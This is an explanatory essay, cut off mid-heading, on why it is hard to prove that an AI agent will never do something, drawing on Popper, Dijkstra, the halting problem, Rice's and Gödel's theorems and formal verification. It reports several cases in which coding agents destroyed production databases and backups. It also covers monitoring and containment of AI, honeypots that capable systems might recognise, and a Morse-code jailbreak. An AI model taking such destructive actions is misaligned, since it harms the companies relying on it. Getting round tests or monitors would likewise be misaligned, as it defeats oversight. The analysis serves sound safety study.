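# Why it is harder to guarantee that an agent will not do something than that it will

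## Claims that an agent will act and claims that it never will

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, for example by running commands or calling tools. Companies let agents write and run code, move files and change settings on servers, often with little supervision. Developers and outside researchers test agents by setting them tasks in a controlled environment and recording the results. A single recorded run can prove that an agent is able to do something, but proving that it will never do something is much harder and sometimes impossible. Many of the claims that matter for safety are of this second kind, such as the claim that an agent will not leak customer records or will not switch off its own monitoring.

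A company might give a coding agent access to its production database, which holds the live records the business runs on. Before the agent starts work, someone at the company has to decide whether to believe the claim that it will not delete production data.

Real agents have deleted production data. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), "Unacceptable and should never be possible." In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms. A single call to the cloud provider deleted both the database and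 its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed another database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026).

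Any one of these incidents is enough to prove that coding agents can delete production data, but a record without one, however long, can't prove that the next agent never will.

### Some runs, every run, no run

Call one task, from the first instruction to the last action, a run. Three different claims about the agent and the database are easy to confuse:

- In at least one run, the agent deletes production data.
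- In every run, the agent deletes production data.
- In no run does the agent delete production data.

One case proves an existence claim, which says that something happens in at least one run, while one contrary case refutes a universal claim, which says that something holds in every run. A claim that something happens in no run is also universal, because an agent that never deletes production data is one that leaves the data alone in every run. In symbols, with D(r) for "the agent deletes production data in run r", the claim ∀r ¬D(r) is equivalent to ¬∃r D(r).

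So the difficulty doesn't come from refraining as such:

| Claim | Can one run prove it? | Can one run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes data in at least one run | Yes | No |
| The agent leaves the data alone in at least one run | Yes | No |
| The agent deletes data in every run | No | Yes |
| The agent leaves the data alone in every run | No | Yes |

Proving that the agent sometimes refrains from an action is easy, because one period in which it doesn't take that action is enough. But some claims about acting, such as "The agent always makes a backup before it changes a table," are as hard to prove as any prohibition.

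"It will" seems much easier to establish than "it won't" mostly because of how people use the words. An engineer who warns that the agent will delete the database usually means that it will do so eventually, in some run, which is an existence claim. Adding "not" makes the sentence a claim about all runs. But when a vendor promises that the agent will back up your data, customers take this to mean every time, so the vendor has made a universal claim without using a negative.

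### Earlier versions of the point

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two examples. Nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because failing to find one in one place leaves open that there is one somewhere else. Nobody can conclusively verify that "all swans are white" either. Popper read laws of nature as prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. "The agent never deletes production data" has the same form as a law of nature, and a single counterexample would likewise refute it.

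Two of Popper's qualifications matter for agents. The first is that the logic is symmetrical, since the negation of a universal statement is an existential one and vice versa. The imbalance arises because evidence comes as single observations. It also affects claims that an agent will act, since no number of runs without a deletion can refute an engineer who insists that the agent will delete something one day. The second qualification is that the argument concerns statements without limits of space and time. Nobody can search the whole world for a white raven, but a cupboard can be searched completely. Much of the practical work on "never" claims consists of narrowing the range of cases until all of them can be checked.

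The best-known statement of this problem for software is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. A company that installs a coding agent has the same problem with the requests, file contents and error messages that the agent will meet. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

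The slogan overstates things. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, if a function has a finite set of inputs, passing a test on every one of them proves that it works. Even with infinitely many inputs, tests can establish that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today, which takes only about seven million checks. Such exhaustive testing is rarely possible for agents, because their inputs are long stretches of text and the possibilities far outnumber Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴. Most agents also choose their output partly at random, so an agent that passes a test once may still fail on the same input later.

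Barnett and Thiergart (2024) applied this point to AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. They set no upper bound, because a model that fails may succeed with better tools, different prompts or further training. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

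That is a convincing case of testers underestimating a model. It gives weaker support to the general conclusion that failing to find a capability is never strong evidence of its absence, since the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this point, noting that for misuse by people, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model and need not find everything it could do.

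Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) reached a similar verdict in *The Singapore Consensus*, which set out research priorities following a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They judged current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". One of their examples is a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Song and colleagues list better testing among the things research can deliver, but Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing cannot remove the limit as long as testers judge models only by observed behaviour. Who is right depends a good deal on the claim. Better tests can tighten an estimate of how often an agent misbehaves on ordinary work, but they will not cover all possible inputs.

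### Safety and liveness properties

Computer science has exact terms for "never" and "eventually", which go back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). The paper distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. It deals with programs in which several processes run at once, which have too many possible orderings to test them all. In its main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport proved it without checking each ordering. He attached conditions to each point in the program, then showed that the starting state meets them and that no single step leads from a state that meets them to one that doesn't.

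Eight years later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction formal. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a point i after which nothing helps: the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β whatever, still give a sequence outside P.
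- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone. "The agent never deletes production data" is a safety property. It is violated at the log entry that records the deletion, and the execution still violates it even if a backup restores the data perfectly. A company that cares only about lasting loss may find this too strict and prefer "the company eventually recovers whatever the agent deletes". But that is a liveness property, and no finite record could show that it was violated, because even after three weeks without the data, the company could still recover it the next day.

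Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an agent must eventually finish copying customer records to a new table and must not delete the old table before then. The ban on early deletion is the safety part, and the requirement to finish the copy is the liveness part. Specifications for agents need both, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition on its actions.

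Adding a deadline turns a claim that an agent will act into one that a finite record can refute. "The agent eventually answers" is a liveness property, but "the agent answers within ten minutes" is a safety property, provided the clock is part of the state. Once ten minutes have passed without an answer, nothing that happens later can make the claim true. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and attributed this to the fact that time always advances.

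A time limit on a prohibition helps in a different way. A ban on deletion is a safety property with or without a limit, but if the ban covers only the first six months, a complete log shows on the last day whether the agent complied. The company, however, wanted the answer on the first day. Until the last day, a deletion in the log proves a violation, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the agent won't delete anything later. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this sort of checking to a smoke alarm.

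### Capability and propensity

A log with no deletions doesn't show whether the agent was unable to delete the data or was able to and didn't. Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Song and colleagues consider it necessary to assess both, since a dangerous ability leads to harm only to the extent that the system uses it. A deletion is evidence about both, because it shows that the agent could delete the data and that it did so under those conditions.

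For some actions, the claim that an agent will never act can rest entirely on its lack of capability. If a model cannot find new flaws in well-defended software, its inclinations matter little. The company cannot make that argument about the database, because deleting a table takes one line of code and an agent that could not write that line would be useless as a programmer. It has to base its argument on the agent's propensity to delete tables or on what the agent can access.

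Propensity is the harder of the two to test. One approach is to use honeypots, situations in which an agent could do harm and apparently get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved system but cannot give robust evidence that a system is well behaved, partly because a capable system might recognise the trap. The three database incidents suggest a more ordinary difficulty. In the July 2026 case the agent confused two environments, so a test for bad intentions could have found none and still missed the danger.

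### Writing a claim that someone can check

The claim "The agent won't delete production data" is too vague to prove, and parts of it are too vague to refute. A checkable claim specifies the boundary of the system, the action, the conditions, the period and how often the company will tolerate the action.

The boundary comes first because it determines what the other parts refer to. Song and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which adds other components such as content filters. They note that the same external filter can count as part of the system or as an outside control, depending on where one draws the boundary. In the database example, if an administrator changes the permissions, a claim about the model alone still holds, but a claim about the model together with its permissions does not. In the PocketOS case, a boundary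 around Cursor and Claude would have left out the cloud provider, whose handling of the call caused the company to lose its backups.

The claim also has to define the action. Dropping a table is deletion, and presumably so is emptying one. It is less clear whether deletion includes overwriting real records with test data, destroying the only encryption key, or leaving behind a script that wipes the disk on Sunday. It is usually better to define the action by its effect than by the agent's purpose. The July 2026 incident would not have broken a promise that an agent will never knowingly delete production data, even though the data was lost.

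The conditions include the model version, the tools, the credentials, the instructions, and the mix of requests and files that the agent will meet. They should also state whether that mix includes hostile text, such as instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. The period needs a start, an end and a rule for ending it early, for example when the model version changes.

The claim must also state how often the agent may delete data. A rate of zero is legitimate but keeps the claim universal, whereas a single deletion no longer refutes a claim with any higher rate. The rate also means little without the number of runs. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs a day, or about 1.8 million in six months. If it deletes data in 1 run in 10 million, the company still has roughly a one in six chance of at least one deletion over those six months. A vendor whose customers together make 10 million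 runs a day should expect an average of one deletion a day. Dijkstra gave the general form of this arithmetic for programs with N components. If each component is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ, so p has to be extremely close to 1.

Once these parts are added, the original claim about the database becomes at least four separate claims, and evidence for one often does nothing to support another.

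1. *The database server and the cloud provider reject every deleting command that comes from the agent.* This is a claim about permissions. The evidence is an inventory of the agent's credentials and of the routes to the data, together with an attempt at deletion by each route. How the agent behaves hardly matters, and it may try to delete the database daily without making the claim false. An overlooked password would make it false. Masad's "should never be possible" belongs here, as does one of the safeguards he announced, the automatic separation of development and production databases.

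2. *No input ever leads the agent to issue a deleting command.* This is universal over everything the agent could read, so tests can refute it and cannot establish it. It needs a mathematical proof about the agent itself. No general method decides such questions for all programs, although a proof for one particular program may still be possible.

3. *On the stated traffic, over the next six months, the agent deletes production data in fewer than 1 in 10 million runs.* Here testing comes into its own. The company needs a large sample of runs, a reliable way of noticing deletions, a confidence bound to turn the count into a rate, and some reason to think that the test traffic resembles the real traffic. If an attacker starts to write the inputs, the figure no longer applies.

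4. *The agent is unable to delete production data, even with full access.* This is a claim about capability. The evidence would be a determined and unsuccessful effort to get the agent to do it, with good tools, skilled testers and perhaps extra training. Such evidence may support a claim about some difficult scientific task. About a coding agent and a database the claim is simply false, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that relied on it would fail at the first demonstration.

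## What no general procedure can decide

A company may want to know whether any input could lead its coding agent to issue a deleting command, but no tool can read an agent's code and always answer that question correctly. This is true even for programs much simpler than agents. The limit follows from the fact that no general procedure can decide whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

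Some programs finish, and others run forever because they repeat the same steps or search for something that doesn't exist. The halting problem is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program will finish. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, which means no single procedure answers it correctly for every case in finite time.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that someone has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p stops on x. With H available, it is easy to write a program G that takes a program p and does the following:

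1. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own code.
2. If H reports that p stops, run forever.
3. If H reports that p runs forever, stop.

When G receives its own code as input, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

Half of the halting problem remains solvable, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. Computer scientists call a property confirmable if some procedure eventually answers yes for every case that has the property and never for a case that lacks it. Running forever is not confirmable. If a procedure could confirm that programs run forever, one could run that procedure alongside any program and wait until either the program stopped or the procedure answered yes. One of these would always happen, which would solve the halting problem.

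### Deleting data if a computation stops

A two-line program connects this result to the database:

1. Run program p on input x, sealed off from everything else.
2. Delete the production data.

Given any program p and input x, we can write a second program that simulates p on x and then deletes the data. This second program deletes the data if and only if p stops on x, so anyone who could decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes the data could also solve the halting problem, which no general procedure can do. As with halting, watching a program that deletes the data will eventually confirm that it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never deletes the data, that it never will.

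This limit is stricter than the one Popper and Dijkstra described, which came from seeing only some of the cases. No method works for every program, even when the checker has the complete code and as much time as it needs.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with "harm humans" in place of "delete the data". It defines containment as a control strategy that blocks a program when running it would harm people and allows it otherwise. This requires deciding whether the program would do harm, which no algorithm can do in every case. To apply this result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine can run any program and that the world can supply any input.

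Rice's theorem of 1953 is a more general result. It applies to any set of programs defined only by their behaviour, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, either both belong to the set or neither does. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to such a set, unless the set contains all programs or none. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. It is easy to check whether a program contains the word "DELETE", for example, but that doesn't establish whether the program deletes anything.

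Today's agents come close to meeting the assumption about running any program. A language model on its own does a limited amount of work for each word it produces, but an agent also runs tools and feeds their output back to the model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that uses a computer to run program p on the user's input and, if p stops, to run a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe on exactly those inputs on which p stops. For some programs p, no algorithm can decide which inputs those are, and none can list all the safe ones. This is true even for a single agent with fixed and fully visible code, where only the input varies. Choosing outputs at random makes no difference in principle, because one can treat the random choices as part of the input.

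### Never act, never leak, always answer

Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between a property whose violations can at least be caught and one for which neither side is confirmable. Pérez-Acle proved in November 2026 that this distinction separates familiar rules from one another. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. There are three rules:

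- *Never act.* The program never performs a forbidden operation.
- *Never leak.* The program publishes the same output whichever of two secret values it holds.
- *Always answer.* The program eventually returns a valid answer to every request.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | Yes | No |
| Never leak | No | No |
| Always answer | No | No |
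| Any of the three, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

The first row is the database case. The following example shows why the third row has two "no" entries. For any computation M, we can write a program that receives requests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. On request n, the program runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers. The program therefore answers every request if M never stops, but if M stops at step 500, for example, it never answers request 500 or any after it. So confirming that the program always answers requires confirming that M never stops, which no general procedure can do.

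Violations are no easier to confirm. A program could ignore the request, run M, and answer only when M stops. It would break the rule exactly when M never stops, which again no general procedure can confirm.

The second row is more surprising, because comparing the two outputs doesn't always reveal a leak. It does if they contain different values in the same place. But if one output has a line that the other lacks, the other run may have finished without publishing the line, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. Pérez-Acle's observer can't see the clock or tell a finished run from a silent one, and the result would be different for a different observer.

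The ranking depends on how many times "for all" or "there exists" appears in each claim. Let B(p, t) mean that program p has deleted the data by step t, and let A(p, n, t) mean that p has answered request n by step t. A computer can check either one by running p for t steps.

- "p deletes the data" means ∃t B(p, t). It needs one "there exists", and finding a suitable t confirms it.
- "p never deletes the data" means ∀t ¬B(p, t). It needs one "for all", and finding a single bad t refutes it.
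- "p always answers" means ∀n ∃t A(p, n, t). It needs a "there exists" inside a "for all", and no finite record confirms or refutes it.

Logicians call this ranking the arithmetical hierarchy. Pérez-Acle proved that no rewording can move "always answer" or "never leak" down to the simpler level. Even a hypothetical device that solved every halting problem would decide only the "never act" rule.

So guaranteeing that an agent will do something isn't always easier than guaranteeing that it won't. The duty to answer is harder to certify than a ban on a specified event, such as a deletion. Pérez-Acle describes it as harder to certify than any prohibition, but that is too strong, because "never leak" is a prohibition in the everyday sense and has the same rank as "always answer".

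Small changes to a duty alter its rank. "The agent eventually answers this request" needs only one "there exists", so an answer confirms it. "The agent answers every request within ten minutes" needs only one "for all", so it has the same rank as "never deletes". A promise that an agent will always finish its tasks, with no deadline, is harder to certify than a promise that it will never delete data.

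A more general result applies to any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others. The rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. Whichever group that program falls into, no general procedure can confirm that a program belongs to it, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act. Pérez-Acle advises wording requirements as something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This works when the requirement covers a limited number of stated inputs. If it covers every possible input, the difficulty returns, because the requirement is again a claim about all cases.

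### True claims that arithmetic cannot prove

The same asymmetry appears in mathematical proof. Every true statement of the form "this computation stops" can be proved from the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because a complete record of the run can be turned into a proof step by step.

Arithmetic doesn't prove every true statement of the form "this computation never stops". A computer can list all the proofs in arithmetic one after another. If every computation that runs forever had a proof of that fact, searching the list would confirm it, but no general procedure can confirm this for every such computation. So, as long as arithmetic never proves that a computation runs forever when it actually stops, some programs never delete the data but can't be proved harmless in arithmetic.

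This is a form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which states that any consistent formal system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) names both Gödel's theorem and Rice's as obstacles to certifying a fixed AI system over unlimited inputs.

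Gödel's second theorem gives an example. Suppose a program goes through the proofs of arithmetic in order and deletes the data if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the program searches forever and the data is safe. But a proof that the program never deletes anything would amount to a proof that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove this about itself. Set theory, a stronger system, can prove that arithmetic is consistent, and so that the program is harmless. But if the program searches the proofs of set theory instead, set theory can't prove it harmless. Each system has a program of this kind that it can't prove harmless, though a stronger system may be able to.

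Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, applied this idea to an AI system that checks programs. They assume that the checker, A, always finishes, never makes a false claim and may answer "don't know". Their argument uses a program that runs A on the program's own code, does harm if A certifies the program as harmless, and otherwise stops. If A certified this program, the certification would be false, so A doesn't certify it and the program does no harm. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this proof, yet A can't certify that the program is harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system can't be accurate, trusted and as good as people at such reasoning all at once.

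Their result is weaker evidence of human superiority than it may seem. The human proof relies on the premise that A is accurate. A checker extended with that premise can handle the old program but fails on a new program built around the extended checker. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about extending the system, and say that they aren't arguing that people reason better in general.

The harmless programs that a certifier fails to certify don't have to be large or strange. Pérez-Acle showed how to build one for any sound certifier that is about as long as the certifier itself. He did this for four simple certifiers, each time adding fewer than 950 characters to the certifier's code. Franco and Gershenson's example is an agent that requests the same harmless tool at every step, forever, and still isn't certified.

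### Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

Programs that are hard to certify can also come from ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and delete the data if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true.

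Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without acting. Other researchers have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. But the conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026, so nobody could certify that the program would never act. The test could catch violations, since a similar program, designed to act on finding a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, did so at step 1,001.

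The Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until recently. This conjecture of 1859 is about the distribution of prime numbers, and its usual statement involves complex numbers, which don't obviously lend themselves to a search. But in 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

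σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1.

A program can therefore look for a number that breaks this inequality and delete the data if it finds one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed this proof and a later 76,000-line version with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Together with Lagarias's result, the proof guarantees that the program will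 never delete anything.

The program's code and behaviour were the same on 19 November as on 21 November. More testing could not have proved that the program never deletes the data, since every test would only have covered more numbers. A single number would have been enough to show that it does, but even the shorter version of the proof that it never does is 76,000 lines long.

### Particular programs can still be provable

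Some "never" claims can still be proved. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to reading the containment result as ruling out all such proofs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is entirely predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers usually want to know about particular programs, which they can write in ways that make them easier to verify.

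The logic supports CSER. Although no single procedure works for every program, each program has one that works in the technical sense, because either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct for it. The difficulty is knowing which. Undecidability therefore applies only to infinite collections of cases, such as all programs or all possible inputs to one agent.

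Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a superintelligence would be too general to verify this way, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still solve the problems people care about.

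Each side is partly right about coding agents. These agents have to write and run code, so companies normally give them tools that can run any program, without the restriction CSER has in mind. But being able to run any program doesn't make every fact about an agent unprovable. If the agent's commands can reach only a temporary copy of the database, someone may be able to prove that the original is safe without predicting what the agent will run.

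CSER goes a little too far in suggesting that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach program is a simple loop that a student might write as an exercise, although the student is unlikely to connect it to a production database.

### Adding a time limit

Real computers have limited memory, and companies can limit how long a program runs. If the limit is T steps, a checker can decide whether a program deletes data within that limit by running it in a sandbox for T steps.

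Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can find the answer faster by reading the code and still be right about every program. Given any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program deletes the data if the checker predicts no deletion, and does nothing if the checker predicts one. Any prediction that leaves the program enough time to act is therefore wrong, so a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on this program.

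Pérez-Acle ran this contest with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven included one that simulated it for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin. At every limit, each of the seven was wrong about the program written to defeat it.

The proof doesn't rest on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. But each of these programs defeats one particular checker, and a different checker may judge the same program immediately. In Panigrahy and Sharan's version, for example, the program that the checker can't settle in time has a short proof that people can follow. The result also doesn't cover checkers that are allowed to answer "don't know", or how long checking takes on average.

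Limited memory gives even weaker reassurance. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't deleted anything after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never delete anything. With only 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ steps. Franco and Gershenson found that safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete for agents with a limited context, limited values and limited running time. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

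### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

The programs in these proofs are built to defeat a checker, so it is fair to ask how often the problem arises without an adversary. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested whether they performed a forbidden operation within a set number of steps. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Short tests missed many of the unsafe programs, but somewhat longer tests caught almost all of them:

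| Length of test | Unsafe programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

The 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but it missed more as programs got longer. At every length, the median unsafe program first performed the forbidden operation between steps 2 and 6. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

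That is good evidence about random programs of up to 24 instructions, but a weak basis for deciding how long to test an agent. Agents' programs are far larger and are not random. Code that checks for old records once a month, for example, may run for millions of steps before it could first delete the wrong records. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how real agents behave and notes that a different mix of programs would give different rates.

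Lengthening the test from 64 to 4,096 steps also didn't reduce how often it wrongly rejected programs that complied with the "never leak" rule. It rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of them, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle traced the errors at the two longest settings he examined to programs that published the same endless output at different speeds, so wherever the test stopped, one output was ahead of the other and the two looked different.

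### Building agents that must stop

If the difficulty comes from programs that might run forever, one response is to build only systems that must stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always meets a given standard, so they suggest building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to certify a finished system of unknown design.

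An ordinary neural network meets the first condition because it performs a fixed number of operations and then produces its output. If its input has L bits, one can in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation, in which a judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

They recognise that an agent can undo this guarantee by calling the model repeatedly in a loop, so a model that always stops can become part of a system that doesn't. The judge may approve each output separately without assessing the whole sequence. They propose forcing the entire system into a final state after a limited number of steps, for example with a counter that covers the outer loop as well as the model.

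Even if a program always stops, it can be undecidable whether it will never do something. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, runs some computation M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This program finishes on every input, but whether it always outputs 0 depends on whether M runs forever, which no general procedure can decide. An agent therefore needs a limit on the size of its input as well as a guarantee that it stops. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem in their neural network example by also fixing the input size.

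Even then, the check may take far too long to run. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable, but one machine running a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to complete them. They acknowledge that stopping makes the question decidable but does not make the answer favourable, and that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. In the database example, an agent can also stop after scheduling a script that deletes the data on Sunday, so the step limit has to cover whatever the agent leaves running.

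### The case against general guarantees

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more broadly from results like these that even if people agree on exactly how an AI system should behave, they generally can't guarantee that it will behave that way across open-ended conditions of use. He cites Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), which covers two kinds of system. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal found it undecidable whether the system meets a given standard on every input. For simple neural networks, the question is decidable but NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. According to Großmann, another result is that a finite number of observations generally can't certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

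Großmann also considers monitoring a system during use instead of certifying it beforehand. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues on the difficulty of predicting harm, and Ball and colleagues, who prove that some models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. He argues that even rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times.

He accepts that these are worst-case results but argues that a general guarantee has to hold in the worst case. That is a good argument against promising a certificate for every AI system in every situation. It doesn't justify his title's blanket claim that alignment isn't solvable, and his text allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. His example is restricting an agent to approved actions, which is close to what the company with the database needs. The company needs a proof about one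 system and one action, and it can choose a system for which such a proof is possible.

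## Proving that a particular system never does something

A proof that a system never does something has to cover every possible run without going through the runs one by one. Engineers usually manage this with an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Lamport's proof about the message buffer used one. The argument has three parts:

1. The starting state satisfies the condition.
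2. Whenever a state satisfies the condition, so does every state that the system can reach from it in one step.
3. No state that satisfies the condition is a forbidden state.

If all three hold, the invariant is still true after any number of steps, so the system never enters a forbidden state. In symbols, let S₀ be the set of starting states, I the set of states that satisfy the invariant, and B the set of forbidden states. The proof has to establish that S₀ ⊆ I, step(I) ⊆ I and I ∩ B = ∅.

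The hard part is finding a condition that works. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and adds 2 at every step, and we want to prove that x is never 7. The obvious condition, "x is not 7", fails at part 2, because x = 5 satisfies it and the next value is 7. The program never reaches 5, but the condition doesn't exclude it. The condition "x is even" passes all three parts, and it rules out every odd number, including 7.

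Likewise, "no production data has been deleted" is a poor invariant for the database, because it holds even when the agent has just found an administrator's password and could delete the data with its next command. A better candidate is "the data is intact, and neither the agent nor anything it has started holds or can obtain credentials that permit deletion". Proving that every step preserves this requires knowing all the ways of obtaining those credentials.

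### The seL4 kernel

The best-known success of this method is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls access to memory and hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. It ran to about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked it. Much of the work went into invariants, such as that every pointer in the kernel's memory leads to an object of the right type.

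In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code all work correctly. Later work dropped the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The assumption about hardware remains, so a faulty memory chip can still break the kernel without contradicting the proof.

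The proof also covers only the kernel. If a program running on seL4 has permission to delete a file and deletes it, the kernel has behaved as specified.

Programmers wrote seL4 with the proof in mind. Every line of code had a purpose, which suggested what the invariants should be. Training produces a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody chooses them individually to satisfy a condition. Researchers who want proofs about networks have therefore concentrated on simpler claims.

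### A worked example with two units

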